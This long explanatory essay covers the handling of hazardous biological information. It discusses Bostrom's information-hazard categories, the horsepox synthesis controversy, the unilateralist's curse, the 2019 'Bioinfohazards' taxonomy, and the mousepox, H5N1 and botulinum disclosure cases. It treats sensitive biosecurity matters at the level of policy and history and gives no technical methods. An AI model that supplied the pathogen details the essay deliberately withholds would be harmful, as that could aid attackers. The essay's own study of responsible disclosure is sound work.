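# Bioinfohazards: handling dangerous biological information in open research communities

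## What an information hazard is, and why biology raises the problem

A bioinfohazard is true biological information whose spread could cause harm or help someone to cause it. Biologists, biosecurity specialists and philosophers have long discussed whom a researcher should tell when she learns such information. Suppose she discovers something about a virus that would help a vaccine maker and an attacker equally. She can publish it, show it to a few people or keep it to herself.

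Biologists usually discuss this problem as dual-use research. Someone could misuse nearly any result in biology, so policymakers work with a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. The definition does not depend on the researcher's motives. As Imperiale (2018) explains in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, scientists do such work for its potential benefits, and the worry is about what other people might do with the results.

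### Bostrom's catalogue of harms

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information, such as a report that a safe medicine causes cancer, although that can do damage too. He lists ways in which knowledge can hurt people, but does not try to establish how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. A finding can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing, and Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

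Nick Bostrom sorts information hazards first by how the information travels, and names six modes: data, idea, attention, template, signalling and evocation. Template hazards come from examples that people copy, signalling hazards come from what a message reveals about its sender, and evocation hazards come from the state of mind that a vivid presentation can trigger. Data, idea and attention hazards matter more for biology than these three.

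A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as a lethal pathogen's genome or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb to start working on one. Showing that something is possible, even without explaining how, is also a hazard because it makes someone more likely to try to repeat it.

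Attention hazards are easier to overlook because they involve ideas or data that are already public. A person who wants to do harm must search among many possible methods, and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens that search, even a defender explaining what worries her. Repeating information can therefore be harmful even if it is already on the internet. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

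Bostrom also sorts information hazards by the kind of harm. In an enemy hazard, information makes an existing or potential enemy stronger. For example, a country invents a weapon, the design leaks, and its soldiers face that weapon in the next war. In a development hazard, progress in some field gives people new capabilities that can lead to accidents or be abused by all sorts of people, groups or states. Physicists who had entered their profession for the joy of discovery found themselves complicit in Hiroshima. Bostrom admits that the line between the categories is vague and that some technologies belong in both.

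Bostrom's discussion of biology combines a data hazard with a development hazard. The genomes of many extremely dangerous pathogens are public, and DNA synthesis machines keep improving and spreading. A genome that was useful only to researchers when they published it can therefore become more dangerous years later, even though the sequence has not changed. Governments cannot lock away a sequence that thousands of people have copied the way they can lock away a virus. Bostrom also notes that the same research improves treatments and our understanding of our own vulnerabilities, so the hazard is not a simple reason to stop it.

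### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues described in *PLOS ONE* how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it. Almost nobody is immune to it today. Tonix, the pharmaceutical company that paid for the work, hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine.

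*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) describes how the news came out in stages. Evans told a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and *Science* reported it to a wide readership that July. Two journals rejected the manuscript before *PLOS ONE* accepted it.

Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that nobody had published an account of making a virus so close to smallpox before. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a 2026 history, adds that such a synthesis had previously seemed infeasible. Knowing that it can be done is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and even a reader who skips the methods section learns that much.

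The methods are the data hazard, and experts disagreed about how large it is. Grant McFadden, the poxvirus specialist who chaired the journal's review committee, called the technical advance "fairly minor" in an interview for NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the same reporter that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Noyce and Evans, who co-wrote the paper, accept in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that their work is dual-use research of concern. They defend publication by arguing that talented scientists don't need a blueprint and that everyone else lacks the training, insider knowledge and facilities to use one. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and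 Gronvall also expected the work to remain technically hard after publication, which would rule out some kinds of attacker.

This defence applies to experts, who do not need the paper, and novices, who cannot use it. It applies less well to a capable group in between, which might otherwise have given up or lost years to uncertainty. Inglesby has such a group in mind when he writes that the paper lowers barriers for a determined scientific team. Thiel, who handled the manuscript as academic editor, calls the concern valid in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) but sees no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning. The dispute depends largely on how many such groups exist, which none of them had a way to measure.

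Press coverage added an attention hazard. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that biologists had already assembled far larger genomes, so it was hardly a secret to anyone who knew synthetic biology that large poxviruses could be made too. Few other people would have connected yeast research to dangerous viruses, but news articles about horsepox explained the connection in detail. The critics who raised the alarm also risked drawing attention to dangerous information. Endy declined to tell NPR which parts of the paper were new, so as not to advertise them, and Esvelt deliberately gave no citations when he wrote about hazardous material already online. Their caution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Endy or McFadden is right.

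Attention also depends as much on the audience as on the event. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised the virus long used in smallpox vaccines, another relative of the smallpox virus. Koblentz (2020) remarked in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

Evans and his co-authors hoped the work would lead to a better vaccine and to tools that would help turn poxviruses into cancer therapies. An earlier paper, Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018), found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the commercial case weaker. Inglesby argues that the team could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing the synthesis, and Esvelt suggests that they could have reported how well the vaccine worked without mentioning where the virus came from. Tonix's chief executive defended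 publication, telling NPR that without it the company could not talk to investors and partners, and that a patent application would have made everything public anyway.

Secrecy also caused some of the harm, at an earlier stage. A natural sample of horsepox still existed, and the agency that held it would have supplied it for research. Evans had worried that forgotten restrictions on the sample might obstruct a commercial vaccine. The head of Tonix told NPR that he had not known the sample was potentially available and would not have wanted the synthesis if he had. Wider discussion of the plan might have revealed this before anyone had a method to publish. A sensible policy in this case might well have been to discuss the proposal more openly and share less about the result.

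### The unilateralist's curse

The journal reviewed the security risks through a committee of about six people, who discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They consulted no outside security experts and concluded that the paper's scientific value outweighed the concerns. Other journals had already rejected the manuscript, and at least one of them had noted the biosecurity problem. But as Inglesby observes, a paper can be published as long as one journal is willing to take it.

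*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general pattern. When any one of several people can act alone, the act happens too often, even if they all mean well, because the person who most underrates the risk decides for everyone. In the paper's example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a far more dangerous form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people build defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think it too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

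The arithmetic is short. Suppose that releasing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The finding stays private only if all of them judge correctly, so the chance of release is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release something, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If each errs only 1% of the time, the chance falls to about 10%, but with a hundred such people it rises back to about 63%. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) applies this problem, the unilateralist's curse, to a hundred scientists who each decide alone whether to make the horsepox virus.

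Bostrom and colleagues get p from a simple model in which each person's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Whether the act happens depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows, even though the average gets closer to it. If the act really is beneficial, the curse does no harm, because somebody will almost certainly go ahead. The model therefore cannot show that publishing the horsepox paper was a mistake, only that the system had little chance of preventing publication if it was.

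These figures depend heavily on the ten people making independent errors. If they all share the same training and the same blind spot, so that they err together or not at all, the chance of release falls from 65% back to 10%. Partial overlap gives something in between. But shared errors also take away most of the value of consultation. A majority vote is an excellent safeguard when errors are independent, because the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is roughly 1 in 7,000. When errors are fully shared, a vote fails 10% of the time, as often as one person deciding alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that real people seldom have independent information, and they treat shared optimism as a separate problem from the curse. A panel of poxvirus researchers who, in McFadden's description, pretty much all know one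 another may be prone to shared optimism.

The remedy in the published article is a "principle of conformity". Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tilt towards action. There are three ways to get there:

- People can pool their evidence and talk. For an information hazard this may defeat the purpose, because the discussion can itself be the disclosure.
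- Each person can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and discount her own judgement accordingly. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero.
- People can keep their opinions and still defer in what they do, to an existing institution, to a majority vote, or to their best guess at how a vote would go.

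The principle also covers vetoes. If any single reviewer could block a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer would decide, and too little would appear.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the mathematics but stresses that the result concerns people who ignore what acting alone implies about their own judgement. Fully rational altruists would correct for it, though even they would do far better with a vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise a more damaging objection themselves, which is that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent, and that the right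 electorate might include the people whom a decision affects. They also suggest that scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, and that the curse helped to offset this. This last reply seems the most relevant to publishing, because modern science rewards originality and priority, which leaves less deference to offset.

### Selective restraint or open inquiry

Bostrom ends his 2011 paper with two responses to information hazards and does not choose between them. One is selective restraint, in which universities would stop treating the pursuit of truth as always good and would ask which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Because scholars are likely to favour their own fields, outsiders would help decide.

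The other is a firm commitment to open inquiry. People who hold this view can accept that true information sometimes does harm while maintaining that attempts to control inquiry do more harm on balance. They can point to history for support. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that secrecy breeds corruption. In a 2019 post, Megan Crawford, Finan Adamson and Jeffrey Ladish discussed the costs of secrecy in biology.

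Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, which he calls norm hazard. Some norms survive only because people expect one another to keep them, and information that upsets those expectations can lead a whole community to behave worse. Truthful reporting is such a norm. A scientist who quietly omits one dangerous result may be right to do so, but her colleagues may still learn from it that papers in her field have gaps, and begin to excuse gaps of their own for less serious reasons. Most of that damage would occur outside the case that prompted the omission, so someone weighing up a single paper can easily overlook it.

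## The 2019 taxonomy: harms from sharing and harms from secrecy

*Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, appeared in September 2019 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers will do the most good, and some of them worry that an engineered pathogen could cause a global catastrophe. Newcomers who shared that worry were often told to leave the subject to experts. If they persisted, somebody would cry "Info hazard!" and end the conversation without explaining why, because the reasons might be hazardous too.

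The three wrote for people in this position. They were also helping to organise a biosecurity summit, planned for February 2020, for biologists, policymakers and amateur "biohackers", so they had a practical interest in what such a mixed group could safely discuss. They feared that unexplained censorship would push discussion onto forums with no rules, where well-meaning people would spread dangerous ideas without realising the danger. They therefore listed the ways that sharing biological information can do harm, and then the ways that keeping it secret can.

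### Six harms from sharing

The taxonomy distinguishes four of the harms by what someone learns and who learns it. They learn either an idea or the details needed to carry it out, which is close to Bostrom's distinction between idea hazards and data hazards. They are either a bad actor, who means harm, or a careless actor, who may cause it without meaning to.

| | Bad actor | Careless actor |
|---|---|---|
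| **Idea** | An attacker learns of a threat they had not thought of | Someone tries out a risky idea, or develops it in public, without seeing the danger |
| **Implementation details** | An attacker who already has the idea learns how to carry it out | Someone picks up a technique but not the precautions that go with it |

Crawford and colleagues worry about ideas because biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative, so a researcher imagining threats may well think of one that no attacker would have. They worry about details because they think better DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making knowledge, rather than applied skill, the main obstacle to building a weapon. This claim is open to dispute. If most attackers still fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom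 write down, publishing details does less harm than Crawford and colleagues suppose.

Careless actors matter because people who receive information may be less cautious than the author who shared it. In one of the post's invented examples, a researcher publishes a report on using a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a population, to wipe out an insect species. The researcher's laboratory contains its insects well, but a sloppier laboratory repeats the work, some insects escape, and the wild population crashes. In another example, a scientist tells a journalist about a disease risk so that pet owners will take care, and the journalist, wanting to give proper credit, spreads the scientist's methods. The post therefore advises people to consider what incentives a listener has to pass the information on.

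The 2019 taxonomy's real-world example of an idea reaching careless actors is rabbit haemorrhagic disease. Australia used the virus to control rabbits, and organisations asked the New Zealand government to approve it too. The government refused, but in 1997 the virus began to spread there. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. The case illustrates the unilateralist's curse well, because a few people overrode a considered refusal. It is a poor example of harm from sharing information, because Australia was already using the virus and it is hard to see what anyone could have kept from the farmers.

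The fifth harm arises when later technology makes old information dangerous, as Bostrom had observed of pathogen genomes. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before DNA synthesis was cheap. They suggest that anyone about to publish ask whether the information could be dangerous in five, ten or a hundred years, and how that risk compares with its usefulness now and with how soon it would become public anyway. Few people could have answered the first question well in 2019, before AI models became another technology that can change what old data can be used for. Taken alone, that question would also count against almost any work on pathogens, so the decision has to rest mostly on the comparison with usefulness.

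The sixth harm in the taxonomy is idea inoculation. People who first hear a good idea presented badly may dismiss it, and keep dismissing it when someone later presents it well. For example, if the first people to propose limits on publishing risky research have little standing and weak arguments, scientists may come to see the proposal itself as disreputable. It would then have been better if nobody had raised it yet. Someone who wants to sound an alarm therefore has a reason to wait, or to let a more credible person do it.

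Idea inoculation fits awkwardly in a list of information hazards. The post's two hypothetical examples are a biohacker whose failed self-experiment turns lawmakers against useful research, and a fraud whose exaggerated promises scare funders away from a whole field. The fraud spreads false information, which Bostrom's definition excludes. In a footnote, the authors suggest that idea inoculation is a kind of attention hazard. They also relate it distantly to another of Bostrom's categories, in which a person is disliked for knowing something, though in idea inoculation the dislike falls on the idea.

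### Five harms from secrecy

Lost progress is the broadest of the five. People who want to build defences need to exchange ideas, while an attacker can work alone and feels no obligation to avoid dangerous ones. If only the defenders hold back, they may face an attack that they could have prepared for. The taxonomy also gives the example of a laboratory that learns a newly found virus is more dangerous than anyone had thought, but keeps quiet to avoid inspiring a weapon, so other laboratories go on handling the virus under the old safety procedures. All the examples under this heading are invented, but the mechanism is plausible.

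Secrecy can also allow dangerous work to continue. Colleagues' objections often change how a scientist sees the safety of a project, and ethics boards, police and lawmakers cannot act on work they don't know about. The 2019 taxonomy gives what it calls a "real almost-example". By its account, a graduate student named Janet Metz told other students in 1972 that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist named Pollack then warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, of dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through.

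Several of these details are wrong. The student was Janet Mertz, and Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, dates the conversation to the summer of 1971, during a course that Robert Pollack taught at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, gives the same date. Mertz also planned the reverse experiment, which was to copy genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. David Jackson, a postdoctoral fellow in the same laboratory, wanted to see whether bacterial genes would work in mammalian cells, so the account may have merged two projects.

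Mertz had thought about the consequences of her work before she met Pollack. As an undergraduate she had taken a course that covered eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, and she worried that success might be a step towards eugenics. Pollack feared instead that altered bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people, and he telephoned Stanford at once. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg listened politely but saw no reason for alarm, because countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects. But the objection had an effect. Yi recounts that Mertz never carried out the full experiment and that the concerns led to a first conference on biological hazards at Asilomar in 1973, two years before the famous one.

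The corrected story is better evidence than the post's version, but only for the narrower point that conversation among informed colleagues can be enough to prompt an objection. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that Pollack objected before Berg had published his 1972 paper on the technique. He could do so because a student had described unfinished work to a class of people learning to handle the same kind of virus. The episode is not an argument for telling the general public or for publishing a method.

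The taxonomy's other real case is the Rajneeshee cult, whose members poisoned 751 people with salmonella to try to sway a local election in Oregon. According to the taxonomy, the true source was discovered only after one of the cult's leaders publicly raised concerns about another member and asked for an investigation of the group's laboratory. The leader disclosed a person's conduct, which a whistleblower can usually report without teaching anyone biology, so even a very cautious information policy could allow such reports.

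Siloing is the harm that follows when each worker sees only one step of a process. Companies increasingly automate laboratory work or contract it out in pieces, and they have commercial reasons to keep their projects private. Someone could order a series of steps that look harmless separately but produce something dangerous together. The post's real examples do not show this very well. It cites the dispute over publishing two papers on H5N1 bird flu, but objects that vaccine researchers went without information, which is lost progress. It also cites an American defence laboratory's accidental shipment of live anthrax, but does not trace this to secrecy. A newspaper's successful order for a fragment of smallpox DNA comes closest, if the company did not recognise what it was making.

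Secrecy may also keep money and talented people away. A biology graduate who looks at effective altruist discussions and finds nothing on the worst risks may conclude that nobody there takes them seriously. The taxonomy cites a 2014 article by Wurtz, Grobusch and Raoult on laboratories that gave up valuable pathogen research because biosecurity regulations made it slow and expensive. Those losses came from regulation, which a field could have without secrecy. A later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum is more relevant. Its writer knew a few people who had been discouraged from entering the field because nobody had published a list of safe projects.

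The last harm is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. Barbra Streisand tried to have a photograph of her seaside mansion removed from a large archive of California coast photographs. Only one or two people had shown any interest in it before, and her attempt made it famous. The same could happen to an obscure paper if a critic publicly demands its withdrawal. The taxonomy also includes a slower version, in which members of a discussion group find its rules too strict and leave to start another group with hardly any rules.

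Their biological example is again the smallpox genome. They think more people probably know it is public because of efforts to suppress it than because they went looking, but they give no figures. They add that some dangerous people might have assumed companies monitored DNA orders carefully if journalists had not written so many articles about the gaps. This last example is a harm from sharing rather than from secrecy, because the articles created an attention hazard by publicizing the gaps.

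### The argument for weighing both

The case that the two lists support has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sharing biological information can cause harm.
2. Keeping it secret can also cause harm.
3. Effective altruists have tended to weigh only the harms of sharing.
4. They should therefore weigh both, using principles that people can state and discuss.

The invented examples are enough to show that sharing and secrecy can each cause harm, but not how often the harm occurs or how bad it is. A reader could accept everything in both lists and still favour near-total silence, on the grounds that one leaked idea might kill millions of people while cancelling a discussion wastes an evening. Crawford and colleagues ask people to consider how bad or careless actors might use information and how valuable it is to good actors, but they do not estimate either or explain how to weigh a small chance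 of catastrophe against a steady loss of useful work.

The authors base their empirical claim about what effective altruists have weighed on their own observation. They say that people turned conversations about biological risk into conversations about information hazards even when the information was already available. They grant that available information may still pose an attention hazard.

The call for explicit principles is the strongest part of the argument, because it does not depend on whether the community was too cautious. Even a group with the right level of caution would have trouble teaching it to newcomers if nobody could explain it. People can also share a general rule publicly when they cannot safely discuss how it applies to a particular case. For example, someone can say "do not discuss specific weaknesses in hospital monitoring" without revealing one.

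### Other reasons for silence

Crawford and colleagues' post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019). Gregory Lewis replied in the comments that he essentially agreed about which topics were risky, but he did not agree that fear of information hazards was causing effective altruists to miss much valuable discussion. He wrote that people were often, and perhaps usually, discreet for other reasons.

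One reason was that biosecurity is a mature field, so a newcomer was unlikely to find an easy improvement that everyone had missed. Effective altruists differ from other specialists mainly in the scale of disaster they have in mind. Measures that help against small outbreaks tend to help against enormous ones, and governments already spend billions of dollars on them. Lewis had three degrees and about five years of experience in medicine and public health. At most expert meetings he attended, his credentials were roughly average and his experience was well below average.

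The other reason was political. Better oversight of dual-use research is safe to discuss as far as information hazards go, but powerful institutions have stakes in it, and a clumsy intervention can alienate them. Lewis used a concept from the taxonomy to warn that missteps could inoculate people against a good idea. Missteps could also discredit effective altruists generally, whom established experts were only beginning to trust. Good ideas in this field succeed when someone wins over the relevant experts and builds a coalition, so he advised people to acquire knowledge, contacts and credibility first.

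The co-author who posts as Spiracular replied that people at in-person gatherings of effective altruists had repeatedly cut off discussions of disease, or turned them into long discussions of information hazards, even when Spiracular was being careful. Some of them raised good and relevant concerns, but many others seemed to understand the "infohazard meme" better than they understood anything about biology. Spiracular suggested that this habit carried a reputational risk of its own.

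Spiracular conceded having given too little weight to political sensitivity, but doubted that a mature, bureaucratic field was necessarily competent. As a test, Spiracular asked whether Lewis and his colleagues, when they had a good idea that someone could reasonably implement, usually found that somebody had already tried it. Lewis said that this was somewhat true. He sometimes found his ideas in the literature, and collaborators reported that people were already attempting what he would have wanted. But many fairly obvious improvements had not happened, because turning an idea into policy requires the support of governments, industry and scientists whose priorities conflict. Spiracular accepted that this helped explain why winning support was such a bottleneck.

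Lewis was describing professionals and Spiracular was describing amateurs at social events, so both may have been right. Neither had data on how often each kind of silence occurred. If Lewis was right about the usual motive, clearer rules about information hazards would lead to fewer new conversations than the authors hoped. But his account also gives people a reason to be more explicit, because someone who says "info hazard" when they are really worried about angering a ministry misleads the listener about the danger and gives her no way to learn how to raise the subject well.

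### From a taxonomy to a guide

The moderator who selected the post for LessWrong's curated list had not previously seen a concrete summary of the risks of secrecy, but objected that the post seemed "more like a taxonomy than a guide". A reader can learn all eleven categories and still not know whether to publish a particular paragraph.

Spiracular offered a partial guide in a comment that sorted topics into two lists. The topics good for open discussion included vaccines and broadly useful antiviral treatments, virus detection, sanitation, ways to report laboratory hazards, and the state of funding and talent in the field. The topics bad for open discussion, though perhaps suitable among specialists, included specific threats, methods of delivering a disease, exploitable flaws in defences, and much of the related synthetic biology. Discussing a flaw is a greyer case if the writer also supplies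 a comprehensive solution, but a partial or difficult solution is not enough. The moderator found the comment helpful but wanted a way to classify topics on neither list.

Spiracular later described a rough procedure for doing that. The writer first estimates the size of the audience to an order of magnitude and notes anything unusual about it. The writer then considers the extreme outcomes, judges whether the information helps attack or defence more, and looks for anything overlooked, such as future technology or unintended readers. Finally, the writer asks how far to trust the judgement, and whether to sleep on it or consult somebody.

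Audience size comes first because it multiplies the risk each reader adds. If a basic fact carries one unit of risk per reader and a specialist finding carries a thousand, telling the fact to ten million people creates ten times as much risk as telling the finding to a thousand specialists. Spiracular used this reasoning to reject the assumption that basic facts are always safe. For example, Spiracular would not want to broadcast the basic fact of the Rajneeshee poisonings to ten million random people, since knowing about them protects hardly anyone and at least one of the ten million is probably malicious. The post itself had used the same case, but for a far smaller readership and to make a point.

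The benefits can grow with the audience too. Anyone can use the fact that a virus enters the body through mucous membranes to protect themselves, and an attacker gains almost nothing from it, so it is better to share it widely. With other information, the benefit soon levels off. According to the 2019 taxonomy, telling one key researcher may achieve almost all of an idea's benefit, and each additional person told then adds mostly risk.

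Fiction also exposes large audiences to dangerous ideas. One commenter noted that near-future science fiction writers often research their plots carefully and describe attack strategies clearly, though without the details needed to carry them out. A vivid story might inspire a poorly educated attacker more than a technical discussion would. Another commenter countered that people can hardly prepare for a threat they refuse to acknowledge.

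Others have since published their own lists. Bakerlee, in *Info Hazard Guidance for Biosecurity Discussions*, gives concrete examples of topics that seem safe and acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about how cautious to be. *Project Ideas in Biosecurity for EAs* offers research questions that its compilers consider "minimally info-hazardous", though they still urge some care. Such lists help newcomers find something to work on without having to judge every hazard from scratch.

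### Readers after COVID-19

LessWrong users reassess older posts in an annual review, and they reviewed posts from 2019 during the pandemic. The user who nominated *Bioinfohazards* called COVID-19 a "warning shot" that made the post important in retrospect. Another reader regretted having ignored biological risk before 2020 and found the passage about discussion moving to unregulated forums prescient. This reader thought that, with conspiracy theories everywhere, people needed a clear account of what well-intentioned secrecy should cover so that they could recognise secrecy that went beyond it.

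These reactions came from a few enthusiasts. *2019 Review*, which announced the results, reports that 88 people voted on 116 posts, and *Bioinfohazards* was not among the top 15 in the ranking by the site's more established users.

In January 2021, *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review* asked readers how likely they thought two of the post's claims were: that in 2019 biosecurity had been underfunded and underdiscussed in the context of catastrophic risks, and that effective altruists had sometimes erred towards shutting discussions down. The pandemic gave readers good reason to believe that biosecurity had received too little attention. It was much weaker evidence about why, because people can neglect a danger even when they are free to discuss it.

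## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

A researcher with a hazardous finding can do more than publish it or keep it secret. Lewis and colleagues argue against starting from that choice, because the danger depends partly on who might use the information and what they already know. Perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to a state or something like one, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. A biological fact might be hazardous if a rogue state learns it but harmless if a lone terrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the money, equipment or tacit knowledge to use it.

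The risk of sharing an insight also depends on whether attackers could work it out for themselves. Sharing an easy insight does little harm if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably have it already. The risk is greater when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since most of them might never work it out alone. A fact may therefore be dangerous to publish even if any expert in the field already knows it.

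Publication rules cannot prevent some hazards. Lewis and colleagues recount that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and started its own programme. Nobody could have kept the treaty secret, and few people would have wanted to.

### Three disclosure decisions

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a surprising result with mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The result raised the worry that vaccination might not protect people against an altered smallpox virus. The Australian government judged that publishing it was safer than withholding it, largely because another group might repeat the work without seeing the danger. Critics thought the paper endangered the public. Other scientists at the same institution said the result was predictable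 and nobody should have attempted the experiment. But some experts credit the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

If the result was predictable, expert readers learned little from the paper. But the team could also have decided what to do with such a result before they had it, while they could still stop.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about experiments on whether the virus could become contagious between people. He submitted a paper to *Science*. A second paper, by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the two papers. The Dutch government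 used export controls, which require researchers to get a licence before sending sensitive information abroad.

Crawford and colleagues are wrong to write that the American and Dutch governments "banned" the papers, and to imply that other scientists never got to use the results. The American board could only give advice, and it revised its position in March 2012. Both papers appeared later that year.

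Supporters of publication argued that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which changes in the virus to look for. Opponents feared that the details would make an attacker's work much easier, and many thought nobody should have done the experiments. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. They also warn that a public dispute over whether to release information rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. A conference audience had heard the main finding before the board met, so the idea hazard had already spread and only the details could still be protected.

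In the third case, the researchers themselves asked to restrict their discovery. In 2013, two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The journal agreed to publish them without the toxin's genetic sequence being deposited in a public database, because nobody had developed an antitoxin. Withholding the sequence left few research groups able to work on a treatment or check the claim, which made it harder to discover that a treatment already existed. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin, which was also less novel than reported.

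This case is a real example of the harms of secrecy, and a better one than most in the 2019 taxonomy. But the checks required only that a few competent laboratories get the material, which they could have had sooner, so the case does not show that the journal should have put the sequence online. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote calls it unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. A discoverer can gain from being the only one able to study a discovery, so someone else should help decide who receives the material.

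### Three principles and a puzzle

Lewis and colleagues offer three principles for handling such cases:

1. Anticipate which work is likely to produce an information hazard before doing it.
2. Describe how, and how much, the information would help good actors and bad actors.
3. Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

One suggested way to anticipate the harm a finding could do is to treat it as a piece of a puzzle. An attack may require several pieces of information, and any one piece is less hazardous while many of the others are unknown. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it may be a practical skill or a broadly useful technique rather than an experimental result.

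A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that an attacker needs three pieces, and has an independent 50% chance of finding each of two easy ones and a 1% chance of finding the hard one. The chance of finding all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.25%

Publishing an easy piece raises the chance to 0.5%, while publishing the hard piece instead raises it to 25%. But once the hard piece is public, publishing an easy one raises the chance from 25% to 50%, a far larger increase than it would have caused before. An author who judges a routine paper in isolation can miss this.

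Lewis and colleagues usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to be worse than overestimating it. They also consider information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. These two pieces of advice can conflict, as they did in the botulinum case, where caution delayed the tests that would have reduced the uncertainty.

They treat botulinum and mousepox differently after comparing how much disclosure would help attackers and defenders. The worst outcome they foresee from the toxin is a new weapon of terror, well short of a global catastrophe, so the benefit of faster checks may justify at least limited disclosure. The worst outcome they foresee from the mousepox result is a smallpox epidemic that vaccines cannot stop. They conclude that anyone who wants to publish such a result to raise the alarm should have to meet a higher standard.

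Deciding what to publish about H5N1 is hard because the natural virus is a threat as well as the people who might misuse the findings. Withholding the findings makes misuse harder but deprives those who monitor the virus of useful knowledge. Researchers should therefore look for intermediate options, such as checking who receives the information, not pointing out a possible misuse, or leaving tacit knowledge out of print. Keeping information obscure in this way has costs, and it may not remain possible as science becomes more accessible.

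### RAND's procedure

The three principles leave open who should decide and how much risk is too much. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* proposes a procedure for settling both questions. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organisation RAND, and hope that other institutions will adapt it.

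While drafting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a ten-question form, which usually takes under half an hour. If she expects no information hazard, she answers "no" to the opening question and skips the rest of the hazard questions. Otherwise she describes the information, the harm it might do, who might exploit it and how she would reduce the risk. She also lists the benefits, including any unrelated ones that the world would lose if nobody did the work. The organisation's leaders then decide whether the project can go ahead.

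The team then completes a 16-question form within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint. By then they should know more about what they are likely to find. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again so that reviewers can catch unexpected hazards.

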